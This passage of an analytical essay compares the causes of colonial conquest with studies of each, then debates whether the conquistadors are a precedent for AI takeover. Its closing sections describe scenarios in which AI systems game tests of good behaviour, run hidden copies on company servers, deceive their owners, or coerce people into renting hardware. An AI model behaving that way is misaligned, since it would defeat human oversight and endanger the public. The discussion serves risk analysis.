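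Hoffman also uses the model to explain the Company's later conquests. With Bengal's taxes and help from Britain, the Company could raise money at a lower political cost than its rivals. It was also a corporation, so it had no throne for heirs to fight over. If an Indian ruler had an even chance of surviving a fight with his own relatives, a victory was worth half as much to him, and he would spend less to win it. With equal political costs, the model makes the Company twice as likely to win as such a ruler. The model explains the Company's expansion from Bengal better than its conquest of Bengal, because the Company did not yet have those taxes in 1757.

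### Does terrain explain Europe's many states?

If rivalry among European states produced better guns, we also need to explain why Europe had so many states. Diamond attributes this to mountains and peninsulas. Hoffman instead emphasises political history, including the centuries after Rome fell, when western Europe had no strong states, and a Christian clergy independent of rulers. China is more mountainous than Europe, which gives Hoffman's view some support.

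In 2023 the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and three colleagues tested the geographic explanation with a computer simulation. They divided the map into small cells, each starting as an independent state. Neighbouring states fought at random, those with more productive land were stronger, and mountains, seas and harsh climates made conquest harder. In most runs, one state came to rule China while Europe remained divided. Either the barriers or the location of good farmland was enough on its own to produce this result.

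The simulation's results depend on where the mountains are. Northern China has a large, fertile plain, and a state that controls it becomes strong enough to take the surrounding regions. Europe's good farmland lies in several areas separated by mountains or sea. The fact that China has more mountains therefore doesn't refute Diamond's explanation. But the simulation shows only that geography could have been enough, under the researchers' assumptions about how states fight and grow. It leaves out religion and inherited institutions, so it cannot show that Hoffman's causes were unimportant.

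### Better weapons or better allies?

Sharman doubts that Europe's military progress mattered much overseas before the Industrial Revolution. Armies in Europe had tens of thousands of men, but most expeditions to Asia had hundreds, and they seldom fought with the massed, drilled musketeers of European battlefields. His article *Myths of military revolution* explains European expansion by Europeans' ability to win local support, "but especially by their deference to powerful non-Western polities". The New York Journal of Books review of his *Empires of the Weak* quotes him as saying that Europeans knew they "stood little chance" against the far larger forces of the Asian empires.

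The first 250 years mostly support Sharman. The Portuguese and Dutch traded with China and Japan on those countries' terms. In 1662 the Chinese commander Koxinga drove the Dutch out of Taiwan. Hoffman concedes that western Europeans held little land outside the Americas before Britain began to conquer India. He and Sharman disagree more about why anyone helped the Europeans than about how much they ruled in 1700.

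Hoffman replies that local allies would not have joined a few hundred foreigners unless they had something valuable to offer, and that this must have been their military technology. He is partly right, because the conspirators in Bengal had just seen Clive retake Calcutta, and an ally who could not fight would have been little use to them. But the Company also had money and ships. Because it was a company of merchants with no family claim to the nawab's throne, Mir Jafar could reasonably hope that it would take its payment and go back to trading.

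The later history of Kandy is a good test because the British attacked it twice within a few years. In 1803 they took the capital but could not hold it, and Kandyan forces destroyed the garrison they left there. In 1815 they took the kingdom almost without fighting. British weapons had hardly changed since the first attack, but many of Kandy's chiefs had turned against the king.

Sharman's argument is weaker for India after 1765, when the Company no longer had to defer to anyone in Bengal. Mysore, in the south, had European officers and used iron rockets that the British later copied. It defeated a Company force in 1780 and made peace on equal terms in 1784. But in the 1790s the Company had more revenue than any other power in India, and the British navy controlled the sea. Hyderabad and, in the war of 1790–92, the Marathas also feared Mysore and sided with the Company. The Company conquered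 Mysore in 1799, then fought the Marathas and had broken their power by 1818.

Europeans could therefore conquer large Asian states without help from epidemics, but it took them much longer than in the Americas. Cortés took Tenochtitlan within three years of landing in Mexico. The British won at Plassey 259 years after the first Portuguese ships reached India, and they did not annex the Punjab until 1849. Divided opponents and local partners helped the Europeans in both places, but in India the Company had no epidemic to weaken its enemies and had to wait for the Mughal Empire to decline.

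Few of the partners who helped the Company take Bengal kept their power for long. Mir Jafar became nawab again in 1763 and died in 1765, and his son had to give up control of the army and live on an allowance. Mir Qasim had the two leading Jagat Seths killed in 1763 because he suspected them of siding with the British. Their family's bank survived, but it lost its most important business in the early 1770s, when the Company moved Bengal's treasury to Calcutta.

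## What can be inferred from so few cases

Bengal had little in common with the Chatham Islands, yet in both places a small number of armed newcomers came to rule a larger population. The causes are hard to isolate because there were few such contacts, and they usually differed in many respects at once.

### The cases side by side

The table compares nine contacts. Two are there for contrast: Māori, not Europeans, took the Chathams, and Italy's invasion of Ethiopia failed in 1896.

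| Place | Disease favoured | Technological gap | Opponents divided? | Could newcomers settle in large numbers? | Time to adapt | Who came to rule | What happened to the people | Wealth now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispaniola | Newcomers | Wide | Yes | Partly | About 10 years | Spain | Nearly all died | Haiti poor, Dominican Republic middling |
| Central Mexico | Newcomers | Wide | Yes | Partly | 2 years | Spain | Most died, many descendants | Middling |
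| Peru | Newcomers, perhaps only after 1532 | Wide | Yes | Partly | Months | Spain | Most died, many descendants | Middling |
| West Africa | Inhabitants | Modest, wide by 1890 | Yes | No | 400 years | European states | Millions enslaved, still the majority | Poor |
| Bengal | Inhabitants, somewhat | Small | Yes | Few did | 250 years | Britain | Millions starved, still the majority | Fairly poor |
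| Australia | Newcomers | Very wide | Yes | Yes | Hardly any | Britain | Now under 4% | Rich |
| New Zealand | Newcomers, less strongly | Wide, then narrower | Yes | Yes | About 70 years | Britain | Now about 18% | Rich |
| Chatham Islands | Neither | Muskets against none | No | Yes | Weeks | Māori, then Britain | About nine in ten died | Rich, as part of New Zealand |
| Ethiopia | Neither | Small by 1896 | Less than usual | Partly | Centuries | Ethiopians | Still the majority | Poor |

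The speed of conquest correlates with both disease and technology. Europeans won quickly where both favoured them, and slowly in West Africa and Bengal, where disease favoured the inhabitants and the technological gap was smaller. Present wealth correlates mostly with where Europeans settled.

Although all seven peoples whom Europeans conquered were divided, and the Ethiopians were unusually united when they won, division alone cannot explain why conquest happened in some places and centuries and not in others. Most peoples in history have been divided, including Europeans.

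### Mill's methods

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described two ways to find causes by comparing cases. The method of agreement is to collect cases with the same result and look for the one circumstance they share. The method of difference is to compare a case that has the result with one that lacks it, where the two differ in only one other circumstance. That circumstance is then the cause, or a necessary part of it.

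The argument about division uses Mill's method of agreement, but it fails his requirement that the cases have only one circumstance in common, because the seven conquests also shared ocean-going ships and ambitious newcomers. The two British attacks on Kandy come closer to his method of difference, because British weapons had hardly changed between the failure of 1803 and the success of 1815, but many chiefs had changed sides. However, the British also knew the country better the second time. Mill doubted that his methods would work on whole societies, since no two nations are alike in every respect but one.

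Spaniards brought new germs, horses, steel and ships to the Americas together, and no large American state faced the weapons without the diseases. We therefore cannot tell from Mexico and Peru whether smallpox mattered more than steel, or whether Spain needed both. Adding cases from elsewhere is of limited help, because five causes that are each present or absent can combine in 2⁵, or 32, ways, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them.

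A few cases are better for ruling out a general claim than for measuring how much a factor mattered. Europeans conquered Bengal's large population without an epidemic, so conquest did not always require one. But we can't estimate from this case how much an epidemic improved the odds.

### Four regions in the right order

Kremer's comparison of the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania has the same problem. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), so a ranking by technology would match the ranking by land area by chance one time in 24.

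If the land-area theory guarantees the observed order, then seeing that order multiplies the theory's odds against pure luck by 24. But the size of the population when the seas rose predicts the same order, so seeing it also multiplies that explanation's odds against luck by 24, and the odds between the two explanations do not change.

Livestock predicts the observed order nearly as well as land area does. The Old World had 13 large domestic mammals, the Americas had one, and neither Australia nor Tasmania had any. Livestock therefore places the Old World first and the Americas second but cannot rank Australia against Tasmania, so it would produce the observed order half the time. This means the order favours land area over livestock by only two to one, entirely because of the comparison between Australia and Tasmania. The ranking gives no reason to prefer either theory of why Eurasia was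 ahead of the Americas, which is the question that matters for Peru.

Even the figure of one in 24 overstates the evidence for Kremer's model, because he knew the order before he built it. Fitting a theory to known facts is easier than predicting unknown ones.

### Looking for better comparisons

Diamond and Robinson took opposite sides in The New York Review of Books in 2012, but two years earlier they had together edited *Natural Experiments of History*, a book about how to study such questions. In it, they recommend natural experiments for studying the past, and also where an experiment on living people would be immoral or illegal. The book's eight studies range from a narrative comparison of Haiti and the Dominican Republic, which share one island, to a statistical comparison of 233 areas of India. Others compare parts of Europe that French revolutionary armies reformed with parts they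 did not, and African countries that lost more people to the slave trades with those that lost fewer.

The Indian study, Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer's example of the editors' approach, compares regions where the British made a few large landlords responsible for the land tax with regions where they taxed the cultivators directly. All these regions had the same colonial ruler and later the same national government, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries.

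The regions still differed at the start, because the British did not assign their tax systems at random. *Reappraising the Legacy of Colonialism* (Bertram, 2007) summarises related research by Kapur and Kim, who found that the landlord areas were generally more productive when British rule began, but that farm productivity grew faster in the other areas during the twentieth century. This initial difference helps the argument, because an early advantage can't explain why the landlord areas later fell behind.

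### Why some islands lost their forests

Pacific islands provide a much larger sample than continents do. Rolett and Diamond (2004), in *Environmental predictors of pre-European deforestation on Pacific islands*, studied 81 sites on 69 islands. They used early European visitors' descriptions to score how much forest each site had lost, then compared the scores with nine environmental features.

Islands tended to lose more forest if they were dry, low, small, geologically old, isolated or far from the equator. Rain and warmth help trees grow back. Islands that received volcanic ash or dust from Asia, which restore nutrients to the soil, tended to lose less forest. So did islands with makatea, a jagged coral rock that is hard to walk on and harder to farm. According to the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *UH Anthropologist Examines Deforestation Across the Pacific*, the model rated Easter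 Island, Necker and Nihoa as the most vulnerable, the three islands that had lost all their trees.

However, the islanders were related to one another and exchanged crops and ideas with neighbouring islands. If one ancestral group passed on a habit of clearing land to the settlers of ten islands, those islands are closer to one observation than to ten. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the statistician Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s.

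*Cultural and Environmental Predictors of Pre-European Deforestation on Pacific Islands* (Atkinson, Coomber and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the data for 80 sites. It used a family tree of Pacific languages to allow for shared ancestry, and also allowed for the distances between islands. Closely related peoples had similar forests, but the similarity disappeared once the researchers controlled for distance and environment. Rainfall, elevation, isolation, latitude and moderate amounts of volcanic ash still predicted deforestation, and together explained about 69 percent of the variation. The reanalysis did not confirm the effects of island age, Asian dust and makatea.

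Atkinson and colleagues also accounted for how people farmed, which the original study had left out. Islands where people relied on irrigated fields had lost more forest, and irrigation was the most important predictor after rainfall. This could be because irrigation fed larger populations, which cleared more land.

So Diamond's environmental explanation held up under a hard test, though in a reduced form and alongside a human practice. The study does not cover conquest, and it cannot establish what killed the trees. Some researchers attribute much of the tree loss on Easter Island to rats that arrived with the settlers and ate the seeds.

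### Wind and years of colonial rule

Feyrer and Sacerdote (2007), in *Colonialism and Modern Income*, collected the histories of 81 islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans to see whether those that had been colonies for longer are richer now.

Islands that were colonies for longer have higher incomes. Each extra century as a colony is associated with income that is higher by 0.42 in logarithms, or about 52 percent. (Feyrer and Sacerdote read the coefficient directly as 42 percent.) The relationship holds within each ocean, so the wealth of the Caribbean alone does not explain it. Years of colonial rule after 1700 are associated with more income than earlier years are.

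Europeans may have taken the most promising islands first, which would produce the same pattern even if colonial rule did no good. Feyrer and Sacerdote therefore used wind as an instrument. Sailing ships followed steady winds, so Guam, on the Spanish route from Mexico to the Philippines, became a colony in the seventeenth century, while Spaniards largely ignored Pohnpei, where the air is calm. Steamships later made the winds irrelevant. The coefficient rose to 0.67 with this instrument.

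Wind is a more plausible instrument than soldiers' deaths, because it is hard to see how wind could keep people poor today in the way that malaria might. But Bertram reports the objection that good winds also brought early trade and harbours, which could have enriched an island whoever ruled it. Wind also predicts the length of colonial rule only weakly. Its F statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, was 6.0, and economists generally want at least 10, although the result passed a test designed for weak instruments.

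Bertram found serious errors in the 2006 version of the data. It listed the Cook Islands, which made up ten of the 80 observations at that stage, as a colony for only 13 years, though New Zealand had ruled them from 1901 to 1965. It listed Niue as a colony for a single year. It put income per head at $21,776 in both Futuna and Mayotte, when the usual figures were $2,000 to $4,000. It also left out New Zealand, a rich country that was a colony for a short time. Such errors tend to create the pattern the study reports. The 2007 draft corrected Niue, and Feyrer and Sacerdote report that their result holds when they use only islands with direct income figures from the United Nations.

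Nearly every island in the sample was a colony at some point, so the study compares long colonial rule with short colonial rule, not with independence. Its result also may not extend to larger places. Feyrer and Sacerdote found a similar pattern in the 64 countries that Acemoglu and colleagues had used, but Kapur and Kim found that districts within India did worse the longer the British had ruled them.

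The study also measures only the incomes of people alive now, as Feyrer and Sacerdote stress, so it leaves out enormous population losses. Puerto Rico had an estimated 60,000 Taíno when Spain began to colonise it and 1,500 by 1530. Guam had 12,000 Chamorros in 1668 and 1,576 in 1742.

### Why neighbours are not independent

Galton's problem affects maps of income as much as maps of forest. Neighbouring countries, such as Belgium and the Netherlands or Mali and Niger, resemble each other in hundreds of ways. If a historical variable is high across West Africa and low across Europe, it will correlate with almost anything else that differs between the two regions, including things it has no connection with.

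Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrated this with invented data. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two values, a "historical" one and a "modern" one. They generated the two sets separately, but gave nearby towns similar values within each set. Then they tested many times for a connection between the two sets, using the ordinary method.

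Researchers usually judge a connection by its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. A value above about 2 in either direction should occur by chance in 5 percent of tests. In these simulations, it occurred in 38 percent. Values above 4, which most economists would find very convincing, occurred in 8 percent. The towns were so alike that the average of all 250 was only as reliable as the average of about 12 independent towns.

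Conley and Kelly then re-examined 30 well-known studies that trace present conditions to the distant past. They added a few smooth geographic patterns to each analysis so that a north-south or east-west trend would not be mistaken for an effect of history. They also divided the places into a few large blocks, usually four, and treated only the blocks as independent. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5 percent level.

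The table gives their figures for four studies relevant to colonial history. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a connection at least as strong as the one observed.

| Connection tested | Original p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| European death rates and protection of property | below 0.001 | 0.34 |
| Towns in 1500 and income now | 0.002 | 0.80 |
| The Potosí labour draft and household consumption | 0.001 | 0.19 |
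| Tsetse flies and historical population density in Africa | 0.002 | 0.21 |

A high p-value does not rule out an effect, because with only four blocks a t-statistic has to exceed 3.2 to count as significant, and a real effect could easily fall short. Conley and Kelly say that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". Their correction may also remove some real effects. If disease shaped institutions across whole regions, as Acemoglu and colleagues believe, then the smooth patterns absorb part of what the theory is meant to explain.

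The four results are damaged to different degrees. The estimated effect of European death rates fell by more than half, a separate problem from Albouy's doubts about the accuracy of those rates. Almost nothing remains of the reversal of fortune as measured by towns, though Conley and Kelly did not test the version that uses population density. The tsetse result did better under a second method, which estimates the effect separately in each block, and was significant there. For the labour draft, the p-value varied between 0.06 and 0.19 depending on the number of blocks, but Conley and Kelly tested only household consumption, not Dell's stronger evidence from children's heights.

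Feyrer and Sacerdote's island study was not among the 30. They allowed for similarity within each island group, but Conley and Kelly warn that allowing for similarity only within many small groups is usually not enough, because neighbouring groups also resemble each other.

### Ranking the claims

The table ranks the main causal claims from the earlier cases by how well the research design behind each separates one cause from others, strongest first.

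| Claim | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups can lose difficult skills | Experiments in which researchers chose the group size | At most 16 people, for an afternoon |
| People who met a disease in childhood survived it better as adults | Similar results in Iceland, Liberia and West African forts, and a known biological mechanism | Living conditions varied too |
| The Potosí draft left districts poorer | Neighbouring districts on either side of a boundary | Few districts, and people moved |
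| Tsetse flies held back African farming and states | Comparison with similar climates that have no tsetse flies | Neighbouring peoples resemble one another |
| Local allies made small expeditions successful | The order of events in several conquests | Few comparable expeditions without allies |
| Colonial rules made countries rich or poor | European death rates as an instrument | Disease may affect income in other ways |
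| Prosperous places became poor because Europeans exploited them | Correlation among former colonies | Trade and migration could explain it too |
| Eurasia's species and shape put it ahead | Comparison of a few landmasses | The possible causes come together |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. Evidence about allies comes from documents, and a historian who can read what the Tlaxcalans wanted in 1520 may reasonably trust that evidence more than a regression on the effects of tsetse flies.

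A claim can also be likely even if the research design behind it is weak. Diamond's explanation ranks last on design because so few landmasses were isolated from one another, which gives few independent cases to compare. But some of its steps, such as the one from having horses to having cavalry, need no statistical support.

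## The dispute over the conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover

The best-known argument from the conquistadors to AI is in Kokotajlo's 2020 post on Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque, which uses their cases to refute a general rule. He wrote it at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of AI. The rule, which he attributed to the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, is that nobody can take over the world without having more power than the rest of the world combined. On this view, an AI system would have to start with the resources of a country like China or the United States, or else grow much faster than everyone else for a while, which is unlikely because many places would probably share in any sudden progress.

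### The case for small advantages

All three commanders defeated far larger powers with little help from home. Their equipment was better than their opponents', but Kokotajlo thinks the advantage was modest. Their enemies could still kill men in armour, and in several battles Albuquerque faced more cannon than he had. In a talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo added that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload and that many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

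The conquerors also knew little about the places they invaded, and they fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's side fought a civil war with other conquistadors before the conquest of Peru was over.

Kokotajlo doubts that 500 Mexican warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better. He concludes that the Spaniards must have had something besides technology, and suggests skill in strategy and diplomacy gained from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Incas had never heard of the Aztecs' defeat.

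This thought experiment changes more than skill. The 500 warriors would have had no ships bringing more men and horses, and no distant king to represent. Kokotajlo himself says that claiming to represent a large state may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience.

If modest advantages were enough in 1519, an AI system might not need revolutionary weapons. Kokotajlo mentions better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda. He imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, but the advisers end up in charge. In the talk, he called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror wins a battle, gains allies and uses them in the next battle, and so never has to be stronger than all opponents at once.

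### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, replied that disease was the main reason Cortés and Pizarro won. Citing Diamond and Crosby, he said he thought epidemics had wrecked American societies before the Spaniards defeated them. In his view, a group with no special weapons or cunning could take over a country if it was immune to a disease that was killing everyone else. If he is right, the conquests show the danger of pandemics, including any that AI might help someone create, but are little evidence about what small advantages in strategy can achieve.

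Barnett did not deny that small groups sometimes take over large territories. He denied that small advantages are often enough by themselves.

Kokotajlo replied that disease could not be necessary, because Albuquerque had no help from it. He added that even if an epidemic had killed 90 percent of the Aztecs and Incas, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. He thought that if the two empires had been a tenth of their size and in the middle of a civil war, the Spaniards would have won in the same way and the lesson would have been the same.

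But a society that has always been small differs from one that has just lost nine-tenths of its people. A town of 20,000 has officers, farmers and a line of succession suited to its size, while a city of 200,000 that loses 180,000 people may have no commanders, no harvest and nobody who knows which orders to follow. Barnett thought a society that had suffered such losses would hardly be a civilisation any more.

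Another reader summarized the disagreement in numbers, and Barnett accepted the summary. Kokotajlo assumed that a state that loses 90 percent of its population loses about 90 percent of its power. Barnett thought it would lose 99.9 percent or more, because the survivors could no longer act together. Suppose 500 Spaniards face an empire of 5 million, or 10,000 people for each Spaniard. A 90 percent loss of power would leave the empire with the strength of 1,000 people for each Spaniard, so the Spanish victory would still be astonishing. A 99.9 percent loss would leave it with the strength of only ten, and horses and steel might then be enough to explain the victory.

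### How many had died by 1521

Neither empire is known to have lost anything like 90 percent of its people before the Spaniards attacked it. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* credits smallpox with helping to end Aztec resistance by 1521, but its figure of up to 90 percent population loss is for all of North America in the years after European contact. *Smallpox and catastrophe* ranks two epidemics in Mexico as worse than the one in 1520, and both came decades after the conquest.

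Historians disagree about whether the 1520 epidemic was unusually deadly. Francis Brooks called it "a mild attack of smallpox", much like those in Europe at the time. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) disputes this using Spanish and Nahuatl sources. If Brooks is right, Barnett's objection hardly applies to Mexico. Even if smallpox killed half the population, as Kokotajlo later supposed, the example above would still have 5,000 people for each Spaniard.

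The order of events also counts against Barnett. Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas (1507-1524)* dates Cortés's arrival on the Mexican coast to 22 April 1519, about a year before smallpox reached Mexico. Cortés allied with Tlaxcala and took Moctezuma captive before the disease arrived.

Kokotajlo overstated the opposite case when he said that Cortés had ruled all of Mexico before smallpox arrived. Cortés held the Aztec ruler captive but did not rule all of Mexico himself, and the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of the capital by the time smallpox reached it.

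The epidemic weakened the Aztecs, but their state could still replace its dead ruler and organise the defence of the city. A loss of this size, at least, did not cause the collapse that Barnett's explanation requires.

For Peru, Barnett relied on the usual account, in which smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac and started the civil war, but the evidence for that is inconclusive. Whatever killed Huayna Capac, Inca officials and armies still obeyed Atahualpa after Pizarro captured him, so Pizarro benefited from a working chain of command.

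Kokotajlo suggested the Black Death as a test of whether epidemics make states easy to conquer. If they do, small bands of outsiders should have taken over European kingdoms after 1348, and he predicted that this had seldom happened. England lost perhaps 40 percent of its people in 1348–49, yet by 1355 it was sending armies to France again. This only partly supports him, because the plague had struck England's neighbours too, whereas most of the Spaniards in Mexico had already had smallpox and so were immune.

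Nobody has settled how suddenly losing 90 percent of its population would affect a state. The answer would matter for a future pandemic, but it would do little to explain these two conquests.

### What the allies explain

Native allies are a bigger problem for the claim that a tiny force beat an empire. Kokotajlo says they made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. His original post estimates that 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors besieged Tenochtitlan against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs, so the two sides may have been about equal in size. The surprising part is that so many people fought alongside Cortés, and that the Spaniards ended up ruling these allies.

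Kokotajlo said he would concede to Barnett if history books showed that people had joined the Spaniards because disease had left them desperate. The Tlaxcalans' decision to join Cortés was the most important one in Mexico, and they made it before smallpox arrived. But Texcoco's nobles changed sides only after the epidemic, so smallpox may have enlarged the existing coalition.

Barnett's objection is more persuasive about what came after the victory. He pointed out that the Spaniards' allies also died in great numbers and only the Spaniards prospered. Tlaxcala was much stronger than Cortés's company in 1521, but later epidemics helped keep it from challenging Spain. Ships also kept bringing more Spaniards, while Tlaxcala had no one overseas to call on.

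### Counting the failures

Kokotajlo had never heard of Albuquerque when he began his post. He predicted from the first two cases that he would find a similar conquest from around the same time, and he quickly did. This is some evidence of a pattern, but because he was looking for a success, his search could not show how many similar expeditions had failed.

When someone at the talk asked about failed expeditions, Kokotajlo guessed that six to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. The two largest empires in the Americas both fell at the first serious attempt, and Kokotajlo does not think the failures elsewhere count for much, because those men had no other empire to conquer.

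The size and organisation of the Aztec and Inca empires may have made them easier to conquer. Hennessy, a historian of the Caribbean, notes that these centralised empires fell quickly to the conquistadors and their Indian allies, while nomadic hunters and forest peoples remained unconquered for centuries. An empire has a ruler to capture, taxes to take over and subjects who may want revenge. One reader of the talk added that the Spaniards at first left most local power structures in place and collected the existing tribute. If Hennessy is right, a small force does best against large, centralised societies, and population size is a poor guide to how hard a society is to conquer.

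Albuquerque is the best case against Barnett but the weakest example of a takeover. Barnett objected that Albuquerque captured trading ports, not civilisations. Kokotajlo correctly answered that Malacca was a state, with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had. But Kokotajlo was wrong to write in his post that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, the year he failed to take Aden, which was key to controlling the Red Sea. The later Portuguese defeats in Kandy also seem to count against Kokotajlo's argument, since the invaders had steel, guns and generations of experience in Asia. But by then the Kandyans had long experience of the Portuguese, so these defeats may support his view that experience matters most when only one side has it.

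### The caveat and its withdrawal

After the exchange with Barnett, Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. He thought this changed little, since civil wars and rebellions are common. He later read three long history books and withdrew the caveat, writing that his original claims had been correct.

He had posted predictions before he started reading, to make it harder to fit the evidence to his theory afterwards. He was 80 percent confident that he would end up giving Cortés more than a 10 percent chance of winning without disease. The first book he read was William Prescott's 1840s history of both conquests. He did end up above 10 percent, and thought the chance might be above 50 percent. He also concluded, as he had expected, that the Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood Aztec ones.

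He had been 65 percent confident of finding that the Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning, but after reading Prescott he called the answer unclear. The Aztecs had gathered excellent intelligence about Cortés from the time he landed. Diplomatic skill was one of the two factors the post had added to technology to explain the conquests, so the reading did not fully support its argument. Prescott also relied heavily on Spanish accounts, which favour the conquistadors.

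Kokotajlo was right to withdraw the caveat as he had worded it, because the Aztec Empire was not in chaos when Cortés arrived. It did have powerful neighboring enemies and resentful subjects, and Peru had just been through a civil war. A better caveat would be that the conquerors needed local people who saw them as useful against someone they hated more.

In January 2026 the economist James Miller used the same conquests in an essay, written with extensive help from AI, on thirteen ways that superintelligent AI could go wrong. Miller argues that Cortés won through modest advantages in information and coordination and a greater willingness to use violence. He argues that a superintelligent system would have a much larger advantage in planning, so it could steer human institutions even if it started with few resources. He takes Pizarro's conquest to show that an invader need only capture a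 few levers of power to turn a society's own organisation to the invader's use.

The lesson from Pizarro fits the months of the ransom better than the decades of fighting that followed. Miller mentions disease in Peru but not in Mexico or Australia, and does not address Barnett's objection. He set out to collect precedents for disaster, so his examples show that a small or newly arrived group can take over, but not how often such attempts succeed.

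His example of the East India Company avoids the argument about disease. But the Company had traded in India for a century and a half before it took Bengal, so the case is weaker evidence that a newcomer can win quickly.

### Two claims of different strength

Kokotajlo's cases refute the rule that taking over a region requires more power than everyone else in it combined. Cortés did not have that much power when he landed in Mexico, and he did not need it, because much of Mexico joined him. Barnett accepted this much. But none of the three men took over the world, and they relied on ships, horses and recruits from a part of it that they did not have to conquer.

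The successful conquests alone don't show how often small advantages are enough. In those cases, the newcomers found allies before their opponents understood the danger, and they could take control of a ruler whom people already obeyed, or of a working port or tax system. Estimating the odds would require a list of the expeditions that set out with similar advantages, including failures like Narváez's. Kokotajlo roughly guessed that there were one or two failures for every success.

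## Which causes of colonial outcomes have a counterpart in AI

Most causes of colonial outcomes depended on an accident that will not happen again, such as which animals survived the last Ice Age. A cause can still carry over to AI if its mechanism could work without that accident.

Whether a cause carries over to AI can also depend on what AI is compared to. In one version of the analogy, AI systems are like the Spaniards, newcomers with aims of their own. In another, they are more like the Spaniards' steel and horses, and the people who own them gain power over everyone else.

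### Disease

Nobody planned the colonial epidemics, but their nearest AI counterpart is a pandemic that someone creates with AI's help or that an AI system causes deliberately.

An AI system would be completely immune to disease. But people still run the data centres, power stations and chip factories that it needs. A pandemic that killed those people would damage AI systems too, at least until robots could do the work. The Spaniards had a milder version of this problem in Peru, where epidemics left them short of miners.

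The risk depends partly on how much AI helps people who lack laboratory skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 could use only the internet. After eight weeks, four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group had completed the core set of tasks.

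The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It also used models from the summer of 2025, which newer ones have overtaken. The participants were beginners, so the trial is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with AI.

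According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk its Claude models pose from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. The company is judging its own products, and the rating could change with the next model. Any rating of this risk still has to be based on evidence like this rather than on the colonial death toll.

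### Domesticates and continental axes

The obvious AI counterpart to Eurasia's crops and livestock is access to chips, electricity and data. A country with chip factories and cheap power starts ahead of one without them, but this doesn't give AI systems any advantage over people. The disadvantage is also easier to overcome than the one the Incas faced. They could not have bought horses from anyone before the Spaniards came, whereas a country without chip factories can buy chips if someone will sell them.

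The axis hypothesis has even less of a counterpart. Software doesn't need to adapt to a new latitude, and people can send it across a continent in seconds. Secrecy, prices and export controls do slow its spread, but people chose those barriers and can remove them. Only the idea of a head start carries over from Diamond's ultimate causes, and it is obvious without the history of agriculture that a head start helps.

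A more interesting comparison is between AI systems and domesticated animals. Breeders kept the animals that grew fast and tolerated people, and AI developers similarly train their systems to be useful and well behaved. But an AI system, unlike a cow, might work out what its developers are looking for and behave accordingly only until the test is over. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has merely taught their models to game the tests of good behaviour.

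### Population and shared learning

AI systems could get the advantages of a large, well-connected population from copying.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, argued in 2022 that AI systems could become very numerous because training one takes far more computing than running it. By his rough estimate, a company that had just trained the first system able to do any remote worker's job could use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. Even if none were cleverer than a capable person, the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run themselves more cheaply, so their numbers would keep growing.

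Karnofsky assumed for the example that such a system would arrive around 2036, which now looks late. METR (2026) reports that AI agents can already recreate complex programs that would take a person weeks. Copying an AI system also avoids the problem in Henrich's model, where learners lose part of a skill each time they imitate an expert.

Copies of an AI model may still be able to do less than their number suggests. Kremer's model gives each person a separate chance of inventing something, but copies of one AI model have learned from the same data, so they are likely to have many of the same ideas and make the same mistakes. The three-hundred-millionth copy might add labour but very little invention. Nobody knows how much this overlap would reduce what the copies invent.

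Copies also need hardware, and at first people own it and decide how many copies to run. Karnofsky answers that a large population of AI systems could find servers that nobody would shut down. They might get people to rent some, through payment or threats, or hide what they were doing on a company's own machines. That may be right, but the argument then depends on the copies working together, deceiving their owners and probably finding human allies, as well as on their numbers.

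The historical evidence that larger numbers decide the outcome is mixed, because the conquered usually outnumbered the conquerors at first. Cortés had a tiny company, and Europe's large population helped him by supplying ships and steel. Hundreds of millions of AI copies would be more like the settlers who later outnumbered Aboriginal Australians than like Cortés's company.

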